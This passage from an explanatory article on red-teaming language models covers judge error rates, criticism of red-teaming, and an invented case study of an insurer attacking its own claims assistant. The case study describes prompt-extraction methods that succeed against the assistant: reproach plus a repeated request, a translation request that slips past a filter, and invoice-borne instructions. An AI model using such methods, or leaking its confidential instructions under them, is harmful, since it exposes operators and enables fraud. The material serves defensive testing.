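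Some disagreements were about what counted as a successful attack. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The model had partly complied, but nobody was likely to believe the story. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

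*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automated judges did only slightly better than chance against human labels. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 112. A judge can therefore be right about most replies but unreliable about those that determine the ASR.

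Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels 92% of the time on the first set and 95% on the second, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers created the first set, but JADES also did best on the second. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

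When real successes are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can report more false successes than real ones. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 4% of failures, and that 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed. It will report 90 real successes and 396 false ones. Cruder judges cause larger errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a pattern-matching testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that such tools wrongly accept about 30% of harmless replies.

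Sampling many replies makes false alarms more likely. If the judge with a 4% false-alarm rate checks 100 failed replies to one request, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested and the lowest after correction for false alarms. Collecting several flagged replies to each request made the results more reliable. Adding more judges helped less, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

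Finding no successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety when the judge misses some of them. Across both models, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes that the annotator found. If a judge with that miss rate found no successful attacks in 520 trials, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 1% instead of 0.57%. The insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing suspicious replies with its real system prompt.

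### Whether red-teaming is theatre

Some critics doubt that red-teaming, as companies practise it, makes AI systems much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should do it, or how testers should report their results.

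Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Testers published specific examples in only half of them. Because crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, they tended to repeat attacks that worked easily and leave harder risks unexplored. Feffer and colleagues add that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers often have no power to block one.

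A developer that releases a model after red-teaming may have fixed the problems first, so the release does not prove that the exercise was theatre. The more serious criticism is that outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed them. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

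*Security practices in AI development* (2025) suggests that companies use red-teaming to show that they are already dealing with public concerns. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that an exercise becomes "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks the fixes. It also argues that testers concentrate too much on the model and neglect the product and organisation around it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets and concluded that the interviewees' ideas of risk often overlook who the user is and the context of the conversation.

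*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises in attacking a model usually stop as soon as it produces harmful content. They rarely test whether a person could use that content, or could have done as well with an ordinary web search. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon therefore proves that a safeguard failed, but not that the model made anyone more dangerous. The objection has less force when an assistant leaks a customer's private document, because the disclosure is itself the harm.

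Supporters of red-teaming accept many of these points. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers call some scepticism healthy and describe attacking whole products as well as models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that red-teaming lacks a coherent theory and is not a "silver bullet". It proposes large public exercises run by third parties, which would address the complaint that companies test themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maintains that red-teaming finds vulnerabilities effectively, although limited access and transparency often reduce its value.

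These replies are convincing about the failures that red-teaming finds, since anyone with access can repeat a working attack. They are less convincing when a company reports finding nothing, because readers need to know what its testers tried and how often the same methods break a weaker system. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another.

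## How to attack one's own system, and which gaps this closes

To find out whether its assistant leaks, the insurer has to attack it with the real system prompt and documents in place. Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of how it organises such work.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws eight lessons from more than 80 of its operations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of what the team tested were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its built-in assistants). So about three-quarters were products built around a model, like the insurer's assistant.

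One of the eight lessons is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes models easy to compare, but it can measure only harms its designers have already thought of. Red-teaming takes more human effort and can reveal harms that no benchmark covers yet. For example, the team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a voice scam without human help.

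Another lesson is that attackers seldom need gradients. One model that accepted text and images was much easier to attack through images, and the team got it to produce harmful content by writing instructions on a picture. In a video-processing product, an outdated software component outside the model let an attacker make Microsoft's server send requests to internal systems, a flaw that a tester who only chatted with the model would have missed.

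Microsoft employees wrote these reports about Microsoft products. The testers chose which cases to publish, and they do not say how many operations found a serious failure or how many releases the findings delayed. Their paper is therefore poor evidence that red-teaming has made Microsoft's products safe. The individual cases are more believable, because a company has little reason to invent failures in its own products and outsiders can try similar attacks elsewhere. Microsoft describes red-teaming as the first step in dealing with a risk, before measuring and managing it.

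### Deciding what to attack

The following procedure combines the Microsoft team's advice with that of other practitioners:

1. Name what must not happen.
2. List every way that text can reach the model.
3. Set the attacker's access and budget.
4. Replay known attacks.
5. Search for new ones, adapting to the replies.
6. Add human testers with different knowledge.
7. Confirm each success in new conversations.
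8. Repair the failure.
9. Turn the finding into a regression test, which checks later versions for the same failure.
10. Attack again.

The rest of this example applies these steps to the insurer's assistant. All its figures are invented.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that the people responsible for a system state what they absolutely cannot allow it to do while they are still deciding whether to build it. Microsoft's team also starts from possible harms and works back to the attacks that could cause them. The insurer's claims managers name two things the assistant must never do. It must not reveal the list of 12 kinds of claim that it passes to a human, because a dishonest customer could use the list to avoid review. It also must not obey instructions in a document that a customer uploads. The managers do not include an occasional rude reply, though it would be unwelcome.

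The managers then have to define a leak precisely enough for two people to agree on whether one has occurred. They count a conversation as a leak if the replies reveal at least three of the 12 entries, in any wording or language. Requiring three makes a lucky guess less likely to count. Two claims handlers compare the replies with the real list.

Text reaches the model from the chat window, from uploaded files and from the handbook passages that the search program retrieves. The testers need to test each source separately, because Microsoft's image case shows that a model can resist an instruction in one place and follow it in another.

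For the chat window, the insurer uses the attacker described at the beginning, a customer who can send 20 messages. For uploads, the attacker can prepare one invoice but cannot see the assistant's reply to the customer. The insurer assumes that outsiders cannot edit the handbook, and the tests will not reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

Microsoft's team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be malicious. A customer who sincerely asks why the assistant passed a claim to a human might also cause a leak, and the insurer would want to record that leak in the same way.

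### Fifty single messages and fifty conversations

The insurer already knows that the assistant answers 470 of the 500 held-out questions correctly. Its testers then take 50 leak requests from a public collection and send each one in a new conversation. The assistant leaks in one of the 50 conversations, a rate of 2%.

The collection contains only single messages, which is common. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 people they interviewed about red-teaming datasets worked only on single-turn attacks. Those who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm, and some found that many of its entries were rewordings of each other. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so company testers may work differently. Some ready-made tests do include multi-turn attacks. In one example from the leakage test in LatticeFlow AI's *Prompt Leakage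 Safety*, the user flatters the assistant over several turns before asking for its guidelines.

Next, a tester starts from requests that the assistant refused and tries different replies. After 14 conversations and 40 minutes, the tester finds that reproaching the assistant and repeating the request usually works, as Agarwal and colleagues found with older models. The tester then runs 50 new conversations, keeping the wording of both messages the same but adding a different ordinary question to the first message each time, and 48 of the conversations leak.

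The 14 exploratory conversations do not count towards the 96%, because the tester was still changing the attack. They still belong in the record, because they are part of the work it took to find the attack. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, a guide from a security company, says that the useful result of red teaming is a failure recorded with the evidence others need to reproduce it, rather than a single lucky jailbreak.

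With 50 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 11% for the single messages and 86% to 99.5% for the conversations, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* also found large gaps in current commercial models. It compared 15 and flagged eight because their success rates under single-turn and multi-turn attack differed by more than 15 percentage points. Even the model that did best against multi-turn attacks failed 7.89% of the time.

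An automated search could try many more variations, but it may keep finding the same failure in slightly different words. Wei and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the attacks in the final set differ enough from each other and that they expose failures in a minimum share of harm categories. The second requirement suits a system with weaknesses in every category. If a system is safe in one category, no search will find a failure there, and the search will look incomplete. The insurer should therefore also record how many attempts it made in each category.

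People with other kinds of knowledge may notice things that a program or a security specialist would not. Microsoft's team uses experts to judge replies on specialised subjects, and people who know a language and culture to test for problems that English-speaking testers would overlook. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* also notes that automated methods mostly cover only English or single-turn attacks. At the insurer, a claims handler reads the leaked list and sees that burst-pipe claims go to a human only above €2,000. The security tester had recorded the leak but had not realised that a customer who knew this rule could keep an invented claim just below that amount.

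The testers also hide instructions in invoices. The assistant ignores these instructions in all 20 known wordings, and after three hours of searching the testers have found no new wording that works. The insurer records both results and the time spent.

### Repairing the leak and attacking again

The system prompt already includes an instruction to keep the list confidential, so the developers first add a filter that blocks any reply containing eight consecutive words from the system prompt. With the filter in place, the two-message attack causes no leaks in 50 conversations.

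The testers then attack the repaired version instead of only replaying the old attack. They change the second message to ask for the instructions in French. The filter misses the translation, and 44 of 50 conversations leak. The filter blocks one way of expressing the list, but the list is still in the model's input.

Microsoft's testers advise operators to assume that a model may reveal any private information in its input if it also receives text from untrusted people. The developers therefore move the list into ordinary software. When a customer describes a claim, the software determines whether to involve a human and passes only the result to the assistant.

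The insurer must also check that the repairs have not made the assistant less useful. The testers rerun the 500 ordinary questions, although few of these concern the subject that the filter affects. They add 40 legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as whether a person will look at a claim for water damage. These are the invented results for the three versions:

| Test | Original | With filter | List removed, filter kept |
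|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions answered correctly | 470 of 500 (94%) | 468 of 500 (94%) | 471 of 500 (94%) |
| Legitimate questions about claims handling answered correctly | 38 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Known single-message requests that leaked | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Conversations with reproach and repeated request that leaked | 48 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Conversations with request for a translation that leaked | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

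Held-out accuracy stayed at 94% through the leak, the failed repair and the successful one. It also did not reflect the filter's harm to honest customers. Their questions about claims handling went unanswered more often because good replies sometimes repeated a phrase from the prompt and the filter blocked them. Removing the list gave the filter less text to match, so most of those answers came back.

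The insurer did not choose a version by its score on the 500 questions, so reusing them should not have inflated the result much.

The last column contains zeros because the model can't copy a list it never receives. The retest was still worth doing because it could have revealed a remaining copy of the list elsewhere, for example in a handbook passage.

Five testers who have not seen these findings then attack the original and final versions, with 20 messages for each version and without being told which is which. Four get the list from the original, so their methods can find this kind of weakness. None obtains three entries from the final version, but one works out two by describing imaginary claims and noting which the assistant passes to a human. That is below the insurer's threshold for a leak, although a more patient attacker could continue.

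### Keeping the attacks as regression tests

For each successful attack, the insurer saves the messages, the model version and settings, the definition of a leak and the original result. It reruns the attacks whenever the model, system prompt or software changes. The testers also keep some rewordings of the attacks hidden from the developers.

The number of repetitions affects which relapses the insurer is likely to notice. If an update makes an attack work 10% of the time, 50 conversations have a 99.5% chance of including at least one leak. If it works only 2% of the time, the chance falls to 64%.

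Cisco recommends that developers hold back a release when the success rate of any leading kind of attack rises by three percentage points, a threshold based on the margin of error in its own tests. The insurer's tests are too small for that rule, because the margin of error for 50 conversations can reach 14 points. Its managers instead stop the release after any confirmed leak of the list, a stricter rule that needs less data.

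Microsoft's team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix" cycles. The aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and the team does not expect the cycles to produce a system that nobody can break. The insurer would therefore compare the effort of learning its rules with the profit from a false claim.

### What each test reaches

The next table shows which attacks on the original assistant each test could have found. "Yes" means the test uses inputs of that kind, though it could still miss some failures.

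| Attack family | Entry point | Turns | Attacker's budget | Held-out test | Static set | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the list | Chat | 1 | One message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reproach and repeated request | Chat | 2 | Two messages | No | No | Yes |
| Request for a translation after a refusal | Chat | 2 | Two messages | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual approach over a long conversation | Chat | Up to 20 | 20 messages | No | No | Partly |
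| Instructions hidden in an invoice | Uploaded file | 1 | One file | No | Known wordings | Partly |
| Working out the rules from imaginary claims | Chat | Hundreds | Several accounts and days | No | No | No |
| Attacking program trained on the assistant's replies | Chat | Any | Thousands of conversations | No | No | No |
| Instructions planted in the handbook | Document search | 1 | An employee's access | No | No | No |

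The "No" entries in the static column depend on the list the insurer chose. If the insurer adds the two successful conversations to that list, its next static set will cover them. The held-out column would change only if ordinary customers started sending such messages and the insurer included them in its sample.

Two of the last three rows exceed the attacker's budget, and the third requires access that the insurer decided outsiders do not have. The testers could cover all three by changing the threat model and spending more. An attacker who uses ten accounts has 200 messages, enough to describe many imaginary claims. The insurer may reasonably decide that watching for this behaviour across accounts costs less than simulating it.

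The table cannot include a kind of attack that nobody at the insurer has thought of. Adaptive search can combine and extend known ideas, and new testers can bring different ones, but neither shows how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed called the range of possible attacks "a moving target" that no dataset could represent.

Later changes can also make the table out of date. Suppose the insurer gives the assistant a tool that looks up customers' policies. The old tests may still pass, but a successful attacker could now obtain another customer's address instead of a list of claim types. The insurer would have to return to the first step, because there is a new event to forbid. Changing the model takes less preparation, since the forbidden events and entry points stay the same, but the testers have to search for attacks again as well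 as rerun the saved ones.

### Reporting the failure instead of one percentage

If the insurer combined its first two attack tests, it would report 49 leaks in 100 conversations, an attack success rate of 49%. That rate depends mostly on the mix of tests. If the insurer instead used 950 single messages, leaking at the same 2% rate, and the same 50 two-message conversations, it would report about 67 leaks in 1,000, or 6.7%, even though the assistant would be just as easy to attack.

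Cisco recommends publishing a separate rate for each family of attacks, which avoids this problem. A manager deciding whether to keep the assistant online also needs to know what the attacker obtained and how hard it was. The insurer's report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The original assistant revealed at least three of the 12 kinds of claim that it passes to a human |
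| Conditions | A customer using only the chat window sent two messages; 48 of 50 new conversations leaked |
| Cost | One tester found the method in 40 minutes and 14 conversations; repeating it takes under a minute and no special skill |
| Consequence | A dishonest customer could keep a false claim below the amount that triggers human review |
| Repair | Developers moved the list into ordinary software; no leaks in 50 repeats of each two-message attack |
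| Remaining risk | One of five testers worked out two entries within 20 messages; nobody tested attackers with several accounts |

The rate of 48 in 50 is still useful because it shows that the attack is reliable. But the decision would be much the same if only ten conversations had leaked, since an attacker could easily try again. If the leaked text had contained only instructions about tone, even a rate of 100% might not have justified taking the assistant offline.

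The report should describe failed searches in as much detail as successful ones. "Three hours and 20 known wordings produced no successful invoice attack" is less reassuring than "secure against prompt injection", but another tester can check it and continue from there.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. A model has systemic risk if it is so capable or widely used that its failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The article does not specify a number of attempts, an attacker's budget or an acceptable success rate. Until a European standard exists, providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

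This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

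*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 55 unchanged but added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can also cover systems built for other purposes if they produce such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text says that safeguards should take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical modification. A provider that tests only ordinary requests would struggle to show that its safeguards do this. The same text mentions red-teaming as a possible lawful reason to generate the prohibited images of children, but only where national law provides a defence.

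The amendment also postponed other duties, including cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The insurer rents its model, so any duty under Article 55 falls on the model's developer. The insurer's chat assistant only answers customers' questions, so the insurer mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The developer's tests for systemic risk would check for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They would not reveal that two messages could extract the insurer's list of claims, because the developer has never seen that list.
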